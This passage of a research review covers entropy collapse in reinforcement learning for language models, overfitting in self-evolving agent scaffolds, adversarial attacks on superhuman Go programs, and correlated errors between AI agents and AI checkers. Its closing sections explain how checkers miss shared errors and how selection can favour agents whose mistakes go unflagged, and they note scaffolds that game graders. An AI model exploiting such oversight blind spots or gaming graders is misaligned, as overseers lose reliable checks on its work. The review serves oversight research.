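Clipping is meant to keep training stable, but it also has a large effect on entropy. By default, training stops pushing a token's probability up or down once an update has changed it by 20%. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens, so a popular remedy called Clip-Higher raises it to 28%.

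Cui and colleagues found that very few tokens account for most of the drop in entropy, so they proposed two more selective methods. At the start of training, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov skips the update for a small random sample of high-covariance tokens. KL-Cov keeps the update but penalizes large changes in the probabilities of high-covariance tokens.

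Jin and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, having tested many remedies on the same 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it only on mathematics, then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, as well as on coding and following instructions. In the columns below, the average is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

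| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics, average | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 |
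| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 |
| Less weight on successes | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 19.4 |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 20.5 |

Protecting entropy barely changed average scores in mathematics, but it raised pass@64 by two to five points over ordinary GRPO with four updates, as we would expect if the model kept producing more varied solutions. These differences are modest, however, and two of the five test sets contain only 30 problems each. The comparison also lists only one score per method.

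The gains in pass@64 came with weaker results on the other tasks, where ordinary GRPO had the best average and the adaptive bonus had the worst of any trained model in the table. A model with more varied answers makes more mistakes when it has only one try. On the coding test, higher entropy during training went with lower scores, with a correlation of −0.89.

In the third row, making one update per batch of answers instead of four kept much more entropy and matched most of the special remedies on pass@64. Reusing the same answers for several updates mostly improved scores on the training problems. A designer who wants a more varied model could reasonably try one update per batch before adding anything to the algorithm.

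*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes adding an entropy term to the advantage, so that tokens chosen under uncertainty get extra credit. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, this remedy made the collapse worse, probably because the extra credit makes those tokens more probable next time, which reduces the uncertainty being rewarded. An ordinary entropy bonus instead rewards the model for keeping its entropy high.

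Their theory also attributes entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Final entropy was lowest (0.015) when training used only answers with advantages of zero or more, and highest (0.884) when it used only those with advantages of zero or less. The "less weight on successes" method adjusts this balance during training. Randomly skipping some updates for successful tokens gave about the same average score as Clip-Cov, so precise targeting may matter less than the theory behind Clip-Cov suggests.

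Cui and colleagues found larger benefits from their own methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Across seven test sets, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 38.6 to 40.4 with Clip-Cov and 40.6 with KL-Cov. A 32-billion-parameter model's average rose from 45.8 to 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. They suggest that the larger model had more unused ability for exploration to uncover. If so, tests on small models could understate the value of protecting entropy.

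A remedy's benefits may not last. Clip-Higher helped early in the runs by Cui and colleagues but later became unstable, and scores levelled off and then declined. In the search agent, it only delayed the collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports the opposite failure, in which a looser upper limit let entropy rebound and keep growing late in training. In that study, both entropy collapse and entropy explosion hurt scores.

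Clip-Cov lasted longest in the search agent. Verma combined it with the looser upper limit, and entropy settled at about 0.73, then drifted down to about 0.64 by step 750. Accuracy on two sets of simple questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750, so the slow decline did no visible harm. But a run without Clip-Cov also kept its entropy, and its accuracy rose and fell erratically, so keeping entropy up was evidently not enough by itself to make accuracy improve steadily.

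Another common remedy is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, usually the model before training. It tends to preserve variety by preventing learning. Cui and colleagues found that it stabilised entropy but lowered scores. Aphale and Liu tried only one penalty strength with the coding model, and it cut the best pass@10 from 0.824 to 0.684 after light pre-training and from 0.527 to 0.461 after heavy pre-training.

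Huang and colleagues designed a Conditional KL penalty that interferes less with learning. It considers only correct answers and penalizes changes in their probabilities relative to one another. The penalty is zero if every correct answer becomes twice as likely, but it applies if one becomes four times as likely while another disappears. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it preserved variety among correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and consistently allowed higher accuracy, over as many as 20 passes through the training data.

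### High entropy with only one strategy

All of these remedies except the Conditional KL penalty act on individual tokens, which are a poor unit for counting strategies. An answer of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 per token has a total entropy of 300. An even choice between two strategies contributes at most ln 2, or about 0.7, to that total. If the model abandoned one of the strategies, its average entropy per token could fall by as little as 0.0007. A training monitor would not detect so small a drop, and an entropy bonus could offset it by making the wording slightly more varied.

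Jin and colleagues found that models with higher entropy give more diverse responses, but more diverse responses don't always involve more strategies. Lee and colleagues tested a reward for textual variety that kept one model's wording varied while the number of distinct approaches the model used fell.

Adding the wrong kind of entropy can do harm. Aphale and Liu tried to fix their overtrained model with label smoothing, which teaches a model to give a little probability to every token in its vocabulary. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 60% of problems in one try, the highest starting score in the study, but its pass@10 during reinforcement learning never exceeded 21.4%. Ten tries can't do worse than one on the same problems, so unless the two evaluations differ, the model must have lost most of its ability within the first 50 steps. Spreading probability evenly over all tokens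 mostly makes nonsense more likely, because few tokens lead to a correct solution.

Measures of behaviour are more informative. In a later series of failed runs, Verma found that the number of search turns per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. The agent's strategy had apparently broken down while its score still looked normal. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning sign, but this threshold comes from a handful of runs on one task.

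### Rewarding distinct solutions and varying the problems

A more direct approach is to reward correct answers that differ from the others in their group. Verma lists one such method, DRA-GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. It estimates how much each answer overlaps with the rest and gives redundant answers less weight, so that they don't outweigh a new line of reasoning.

This is close to fitness sharing, and a simple example shows its appeal and a risk. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem. Five are correct and use strategy A, one is correct and uses strategy B, and two are wrong. Under ordinary GRPO, all six correct answers get the same advantage. If correct answers that use the same strategy instead split a reward of 1, each A answer gets 0.2 and the B answer gets 1. The group's average is 0.25, so the A answers score below average even though they are correct.

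The B answer is now far above average, so training strongly reinforces it. But the five A answers fall slightly below average, so training makes them less likely even though they are correct. A safer design would share only part of the reward, so that every correct answer stays above average.

It is hard to decide which answers a diversity reward should count as distinct. A reward based on differences in text would encourage the model to reword the same solution. A language model could judge whether two solutions use the same method, but the model in training might learn to make superficial changes that the judge counts as a different method. The reward also has no effect on strategies the model has stopped producing, so it has to start before they disappear.

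For agents that act on a screen, the differences are easier to define. *ENVS* measures entropy over types of action and approximate screen positions, so two clicks on the same button usually count as one action. At a branching point, it groups 32 proposed actions and follows up to three of the most common groups. It then trains the model on the results. A model that imitated three equally common branches would have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, at that point. This keeps several actions available where ordinary reinforcement learning might keep one, but selecting the most common groups can still leave out a rare action that a better strategy needs.

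Variety can also come from the training problems. *DéjàQ* uses MAP-Elites to keep an archive of different kinds of mathematics problem while the model trains. This could help, because Jin and colleagues found that models trained on less diverse problems generally ended with lower entropy. But they also found that about 600 problems gave roughly the same scores as 17,000, so a wider range of problems may not improve accuracy much. A model can also train on many kinds of problem and still solve each kind in only one way.

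### Repeated training on a model's own answers

Self-training is often simpler than reinforcement learning. A model generates answers, trains on the good ones and repeats the process. In *Progress or Regress?* (2024), Ting Wu and colleagues described a "self-improvement reversal" in such loops. Pass@1 rose over successive rounds, but answers became less varied and accuracy fell on unfamiliar kinds of problem, which a developer tracking only pass@1 would have missed.

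Huang and colleagues have since shown that some loss of variety occurs even when training favours no answer. They analysed a loop in which a model trains on random samples of its own answers, all with the same reward. On average, the updates don't move the model's parameters, but each one adds noise. If a model chooses between two strategies with equal probability, an update might shift the odds to 60:40 or 40:60. The odds are still even on average, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases.

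This is the counterpart of how small populations lose strategies by chance, even when all of them score the same. The proof holds only under some conditions on how entropy responds to updates, and entropy can still rise in any single step. The effect also appeared when Huang and colleagues penalized every answer equally, though one might expect that to spread probability out. Reducing noise in the updates, such as by subtracting the group's average reward, slowed the decline in entropy.

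Starting with a stronger model seems to delay collapse. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) studied models that learn to shorten their reasoning without checked answers, and found that those with higher initial math scores tended to collapse later.

Newer results also support the reversal on unfamiliar problems. Huang and colleagues trained models for 20 passes through a standard set of mathematics problems. The models trained without a KL penalty did best on similar problems, but their performance collapsed on a much harder set. Models trained with the Conditional KL penalty generalised better than those trained with an ordinary one.

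The instruction-following test used by Jin and colleagues shows the same split within a single model. Training on mathematics with ordinary GRPO raised the model's average score on this test from 22.7% to 29.8% but lowered its pass@64 from 80.5% to 70.4%. The model had become more reliable on instructions it could already follow, but it now failed some others in all 64 attempts. The adaptive entropy bonus held entropy on mathematics problems near its original level, yet pass@64 on instructions still fell to 69.8%.

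## What narrowing costs in robustness

The mathematics model that lost some of its ability to follow instructions shows that an agent can gain on the tasks it trains on and get worse elsewhere. Self-modifying agents run the same risk, because the tasks, the opponents and even the underlying model may change after the search ends. Narrowing can make an agent fragile in this way, but studies often mix together three causes that need different remedies:

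- Overfitting means that the search keeps changes that raise the score on its own test tasks and help little elsewhere. For example, a scaffold might learn which headings one grader likes.
- Loss of fallback strategies means that selection has deleted a strategy that would have worked after the change.
- Shared failures occur when several agents fail on the same inputs, because they have the same model, the same training method or a common ancestor.

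Overfitting can happen without narrowing. A varied archive can overfit badly if each cell keeps the candidate that scored highest by luck, while a single agent that has to do well on many kinds of task may hardly overfit at all.

Shared failures matter most when people count on several agents to back each other up. Suppose three agents each fail on 5% of inputs. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on one input in 8,000. If they all fail on the same inputs, they fail together on one in 20, and the second and third agents add no protection.

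### Scaffolds that fit one benchmark

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured overfitting by evolving a scaffold on one benchmark and then running it unchanged on others. Its most detailed experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout and evolved the scaffold on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. It then tested the resulting scaffold on 40 unseen Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

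Ordinary evolution raised the score on the legal tasks used in the search from 89.4 to 92.8, and on unseen legal tasks from 86.9 to 88.9, but the average on the three other benchmarks only rose from 39.7 to 40.3. The scaffold had therefore fitted something the legal tasks had in common, rather than just memorising individual ones. A test on held-back tasks from the same benchmark would not have shown how little the scaffold improved on other benchmarks.

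The scaffolds that earlier methods produced from the same starting point suggest overfitting. Meta-Harness added 730 words of instructions that largely restated how the benchmark grades its answers. TTHE added about 8,500 words, including two blocks that apply only to documents with tracked changes. It gained 1.7 points on the legal tasks and lost 1.7 on the other benchmarks. TTHE overfit even though it keeps several candidate scaffolds during its search.

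RRSI, which stands for regularised recursive self-improvement, adds seven constraints to the search:

- Each candidate may combine only a few separate edits. The limit falls from three or four at the start to one at the end, which makes it easier to tell which edit caused a gain.
- The model that proposes edits receives a record of earlier edits, their effect on score and cost, and whether the search kept them.
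- If the score has not risen by more than the noise over three rounds, one of the two candidates in the next round is reserved for kinds of component that the search has not yet tried.
- A second model reads each edit before testing and rejects those that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
- A candidate can't replace the current scaffold if it scores below the best result so far by more than the noise.
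- A candidate may use more tokens only if its gain justifies them. On coding tasks, seven more successes in 178 attempts would allow up to 185% more tokens.
- If recent edits to a component have brought no gain for four or five rounds, the system tells the proposing model to remove what they added.

With all of these in place, scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8 gained between 1.1 and 6.0 points on the tasks they evolved against, and between 1.8 and 4.7 points on five benchmarks outside the search. The largest gain on search tasks was 14.1 points, by a scaffold for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. But that scaffold gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so even a constrained search can improve a scaffold much more on the search tasks than on others. Xia and colleagues ran every Opus search twice, and the average on the three professional benchmarks was 43.6 in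 one run and 43.7 in the other.

### Which constraints did the work

Only one of the seven constraints explicitly sends the search in new directions. To find out which constraints mattered, Xia and colleagues removed those on proposals and those on acceptance as separate groups. The table shows the scores on legal tasks.

| Version | Search tasks | Unseen legal tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
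|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No constraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| No constraints on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| No constraints on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| All constraints | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Removing the constraints on proposals lowered scores on the other benchmarks by 1.7 points, and removing those on acceptance lowered them by 2.6. Both ablations remove rules that encourage exploration along with other rules. The exploration rule is only one of the constraints on proposals, so its share of the 1.7 points is unknown. The acceptance rules also encourage exploration slightly. When a candidate's gain is too small to distinguish from noise, it is credited for introducing a tool, skill, memory or subagent if no accepted edit has used that kind of component before.

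The rest of the evidence suggests that exploration played a minor part. The search tested 32 candidate edits on the legal tasks and accepted four, all of which extended a single check that the agent already ran before finishing. The paper names only about nine kinds of component, so the exploration rule would soon have run out of new ones to try. RRSI also keeps only one scaffold at a time and moves to the highest-scoring candidate that passes its strict rules, which makes it close to a greedy search. Its better transfer probably comes mostly from rejecting edits that were too specific, too costly or too small to trust. A run that removed only the exploration rule and the credit for new components would test this directly.

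Some reported gains from evolving scaffolds may not reflect better scaffolds. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared one evolution method with repeated attempts using the original scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, five rounds of evolution raised the average single-attempt score of three models only from 67.6% to 69.7%, even though the search had used the same tasks. The original scaffold reached 82.0% when it made five independent attempts at each task and the benchmark's own tests picked a correct one. The evolved scaffold also generalised poorly to tasks outside the search.

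But some self-improving agents make gains that transfer to other settings. The improvements that the Darwin Gödel Machine found on SWE-bench mostly carried over to other models and programming exercises. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that an agent called AIDE kept its gains on four benchmarks that were not used for selection. One of these covered weather forecasting and physics-engine optimisation, which were not among the search tasks. Scoring AIDE on a mixed set of tasks during the search may have helped, because a trick that works on only one kind of task adds little to the total score.

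### When the underlying model changes

A scaffold can also be a poor fit for a new model. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a search with an archive similar to MAP-Elites. Each cell holds the best scaffold for one combination of the part an edit changes and the failure it is meant to fix. The search always builds on the best scaffold overall but can combine it with ideas from other cells.

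On hard math problems, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model often used up its reasoning budget without giving an answer. The search found a scaffold that helped the model recover from this, which raised its score by 11.7 points. The same scaffold raised a much larger Qwen model's score by 11.0 points, because that model had the same problem. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 1.5 points, because Gemini's main problem was reasoning too little. Making Gemini reason more raised its score by 15.3 points, but adding that change to the larger Qwen model's scaffold lowered that model's score by 15.7 points.

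This fragility arises because the scaffold solved a real problem that the new model didn't have, which is different from overfitting to particular tasks or a shared failure. An archive could supply a fallback if it contained a scaffold suited to the new model, but nothing in a search based on one model's failures favors fixes for faults that model lacks. If the model is likely to change, running part of the search with a second model would make more sense than storing more scaffolds evolved for the first.

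HarnessBank's gains held up fairly well on unseen tasks from the same benchmarks. On the six benchmarks with clear gains, the improvement on test tasks was between 65% and 148% of the improvement on search tasks. In a comparison on five benchmarks, HarnessBank had statistically significant gains on four and the Darwin Gödel Machine on one. But the comparison doesn't show that the archive made the gains more robust, because Luo and colleagues didn't test HarnessBank without it. HarnessBank also used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its edits, while the Darwin Gödel Machine apparently used the small Qwen model.

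### Losing a fallback

The damaged robot remains the clearest example of a useful fallback. The closest evidence from self-modifying agents is the run in which the population together solved more tasks than its best member did alone, though part of that gap is probably luck.

However, a system can preserve some of a population's abilities without keeping every agent, if it keeps records of their attempts and uses them to improve a single agent. Yan and colleagues built a system that compares how every agent in the population handled a task and uses the comparison to edit one of them. For one SWE-bench task, the records contained six successes, ten empty patches and one patch that changed only the tests. The system then added a check that the agent had produced a patch before it stopped. Across runs, this approach reduced the gap between the population and its best agent by 30% on SWE-bench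 and almost closed it on Polyglot. The Polyglot result is less impressive because the best agent solved 96.7% of the full benchmark, which left little room for a gap.

A single agent's policy can also lose its fallbacks. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained agents by self-play on simplified poker and several other games, then let an adversary block some of their actions. Carefully chosen blocks did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

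Blocking an important action can lower the best result that any player could achieve, however many strategies it knows. This explains the failure to recover at least as well as a missing fallback does. A better test would compare each agent with one trained from the start under the same blocks, because only the difference between the two could be due to narrow training.

### A weakness that Go programs share

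KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far better than any human but has a hidden weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's neural network but could not see its weights.

The main attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate falls only when it is too late, often one move before the capture. The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Language models that lose entropy in training also become overconfident, although the mechanism may be different.

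KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but a retrained version succeeded again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving. The second was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was responsible for the weakness. The table shows how often ring attacks beat each program. With more search, a program examines more positions before each move.

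| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

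The defences did make attacks harder. A new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. But that attacker used less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender. Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in the December 2023 version. Their attacker tricked KataGo into giving away two stones and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

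Other Go programs share KataGo's ring weakness. Without any retraining, the attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but human players who learned the attack have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. One of the researchers won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Keeping Leela Zero as a backup for KataGo would therefore have given little protection against this attack, even though separate teams built the two programs.

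### Does the weakness come from a lack of varied opponents?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only against an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may never encounter the positions that would expose a mistake. If neither side builds large rings, or if both misjudge them in the same way, the games won't correct the error. The vulnerable programs all seem to have learned by self-play, and the vision transformer result makes network type an unlikely cause.

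But none of these studies trained a comparable Go program against varied opponents, so the suspicion remains untested. The weakness could also come from a more general limit on what neural networks learn. KataGo was trained on many ring positions and still failed on rings with a slightly different shape, which human players handle easily. The nine-round defender trained against a series of attackers, each a retrained version of the one before, and all of them used some kind of ring. It learned to beat all the earlier attackers but not the next. That experiment shows that training against many variations on one attack isn't enough, but it didn't test opponents that used many different strategies.

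Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a more direct test in two simple competitive environments. They trained each agent against a population of opponents, then counted how many training steps a new attacker needed to beat it. Attackers needed more steps to beat agents that had faced larger populations. This supports the idea that varied opponents improve robustness, but the agents could still be beaten, and both environments are far simpler than Go.

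### Core War programs that converged and became more robust

Agents can converge without becoming fragile. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve fighting programs, called warriors, for the game Core War. In each round, they searched for a new warrior that could beat the earlier winners.

They first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3% of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw, but the average evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9%. The search had fitted each warrior to its one training opponent, much as scaffold evolution fitted scaffolds to a single benchmark.

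Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. They measured generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors, none of them used in the evolution, that an evolved warrior beat or drew with. Generality rose over the rounds, and one of the better warriors reached 84.5%.

Warriors from the 96 runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the 317 opponents, and the variance of these lists across runs fell from round to round. Text embeddings of the code showed no such trend, so warriors that performed alike still had quite different code. The convergence in behaviour was weak and visible only across many runs, and the fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

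Part of this convergence may come from the measure. If every warrior wins a random 50% of its battles, the variance in results against any one opponent is 0.25. If every warrior wins 80%, still at random, the variance falls to 0.16. Once warriors win most of their battles, their results will look more alike even if they win in different ways. The result therefore shows convergence towards one profile of strengths, but not necessarily one strategy.

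Variety within each run still helped the search find strong warriors. In each round, MAP-Elites kept the best warrior for each combination of parallel processes started and memory used. When Kumar and colleagues replaced this grid with a single cell, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds. Warriors from separate runs grew more alike even though each run kept a varied archive, so their convergence looks more justified than premature.

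The results also support training against changing opponents, although they don't show how much variety is needed at any one time. Generality rose even when each new warrior only had to beat the winner of the previous round. Training against more past winners mainly reduced cycles. With ten past winners instead of one, there were 77% fewer cases in which warrior A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. More rounds also mean more search, so a proper control would use the same number of tests against one fixed opponent.

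The general warriors may also share a weakness. They did well against existing human-written opponents, but KataGo also did well against existing opponents before anyone trained an attacker against it. Training a new attacker against warriors from several runs would show whether they fail in the same way.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares agents that are equally good but differ in variety. RRSI changed the rules for accepting edits, the Go studies had no control with varied opponents, and in Core War both strength and similarity rose together. An experiment that separated the causes could work as follows:

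1. Run one self-modifying system many times with the same model and budget. Half of the runs strongly favour the top scorer, and the other half protect variety.
2. Retest the final agents on fresh tasks of the original kind. From each run, choose five agents so that the narrow and varied sets have the same average score and the same best score.
3. Check that the sets really differ in behaviour, using records of tool calls that the agents cannot edit.
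4. Move all the agents unchanged to new kinds of task, and then to a new underlying model. Where the task involves opponents, train a new attacker against each set on the same budget.

The three causes should then produce different results. If the agent that led on the old tasks loses most of its advantage over the starting agent, and loses as much of it in narrow runs as in varied ones, overfitting is the more likely cause. If the varied sets do better only when someone can try all five agents on a few new tasks and pick one, the benefit comes from fallback strategies. The share of new tasks on which all five fail would measure how much their failures overlap. Five attempts by a single agent should serve as a control, since repeated attempts also solve more tasks than one attempt does.

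Existing test tasks may miss the agents' blind spots, which quality-diversity methods can help find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) used one such method to test TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divided the pitch into 160 areas by ball position and kept, for each area, the situation in which TiZero did worst compared with a reference player. Researchers could use the same search, with the same budget, to look for failures in the narrow and varied sets.

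The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. If the standard deviation between runs is five points, reliably detecting a five-point difference takes about 16 runs of each kind, or 32 in total. One full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost $22,000, so 32 would cost about $700,000. Fu and colleagues paid $90 to $150 for a search with a small model, so 32 of those would cost less than $5,000, not counting the extra tests.

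## What narrowing and diversity each do to oversight

Shared failures also weaken oversight, which means finding out what an agent does and correcting or stopping it when something goes wrong. Self-modifying agents produce more code and answers than people can read, so much of the checking falls to other models. If narrowing leaves an agent and its checker prone to the same mistakes, the checker will miss some errors. A varied population has drawbacks too, because overseers have more kinds of agent to understand and more odd behaviours to catch.

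### How many errors a similar checker misses

Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 10% of them wrong. A checker judges each answer and also errs 10% of the time, either by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. The cases where both err are the most dangerous, because the checker approves a wrong answer and nobody checks it again.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the share of cases where both err as

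p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the agent and checker both err on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, so the checker misses 10 of the agent's 100 errors. If ρ is 0.5, they both err on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of cases, and the checker misses 55. The checker is equally accurate in both situations, so testing its accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

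Selection could make this worse if the search scores agents by how often the checker approves their answers. Suppose two agents each get 900 of 1,000 answers right. If the first agent's errors are independent of the checker's, the checker rejects 90 right answers and approves 10 wrong ones, so the agent scores 82%. If the second agent's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the checker's, the checker rejects 45 right answers and approves 55 wrong ones, so the agent scores 91%. The search would favour the second agent, whose errors the checker misses more often, although both are equally accurate. A search that relies on a single checker could therefore raise the correlation over time, even if no agent acts deceptively.

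### Evidence that models share errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar real models are. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the rate expected from independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their CAPA is 0.087/0.187, or about 0.46.

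Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but after the researchers controlled for it, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

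Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If this trend continues, checkers will share more errors with the agents they check as people come to rely more on those checkers. But the evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests. Showing that similarity causes poor oversight would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

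A checker can also answer each question itself and compare answers. A shared error then stays hidden only if both give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices. At the HELM rate, 33 of the 55 shared errors in the example would stay hidden.

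Using a checker from a different company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but accurate models shared errors even when they had neither in common. On HELM, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

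Researchers have since found similar patterns with newer models and other tasks:

- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that Chen's model predicted from the correlations between pairs.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. That makes the panel worth about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.
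- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models. Errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

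Some of this agreement may not be the models' fault. If the answer key is wrong, for instance, all the models that know the right answer will appear to make the same mistake. This could also explain part of the trend with accuracy, but it can't easily explain why judges favour models like themselves after the researchers account for accuracy.

Choosing a checker from another model family helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier that share rose slightly.

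In the worked example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces missed errors from about 42 to 33. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the checker's error rate to 5% reduces them to about 29. A more accurate checker can therefore be better than a more independent one, provided the added accuracy doesn't come with much more similarity.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The test gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. An overseer could do the same with "this patch fixes the bug" and "this patch does not fix the bug". The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so passing it is weak evidence that a checker is reliable.

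### From separate models to one population

These studies all compare separate models, not members of one self-improving population. They show that similar models can share errors, but not that narrowing during self-modification makes the problem worse. Agents that rewrite their scaffolds usually run on the same model, so their errors may already be strongly correlated before any narrowing.

The effect of narrowing on oversight probably depends on what checks the agents' work. If the checker is a fixed outside model, narrowing doesn't necessarily make the agents more like it, unless selection rewards the checker's approval. If the agents review one another's work, losing strategies could directly reduce the number of independent reviewers. The risk may be greatest when a model trains on answers it has judged itself, because the same weights produce both the answer and the judgment.

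Researchers could test this by giving agents and checkers a fixed set of cases with known answers at the start and end of several runs. If the correlation between their errors rose more in narrow runs than in varied runs with the same accuracy, narrowing would be a likely cause.

### How diversity can burden oversight

Narrowing can also make oversight easier. If every agent works the same way, reviewers who understand one largely understand the rest. If ten agents share a fault, reviewers who find it in one know what to look for in the other nine. If each agent instead has a different fault, and reviewers have a 95% chance of catching each one, there is a 40% chance that they miss at least one. Reviewing only the agent that people plan to use doesn't solve this, because the others still run during the search and pass on their code.

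The mechanism that preserves stepping stones in diversity methods can also preserve unsafe behaviours. An agent that skips a confirmation step might be the only one in its MAP-Elites cell and so survive even if nearly every other agent outperforms it.

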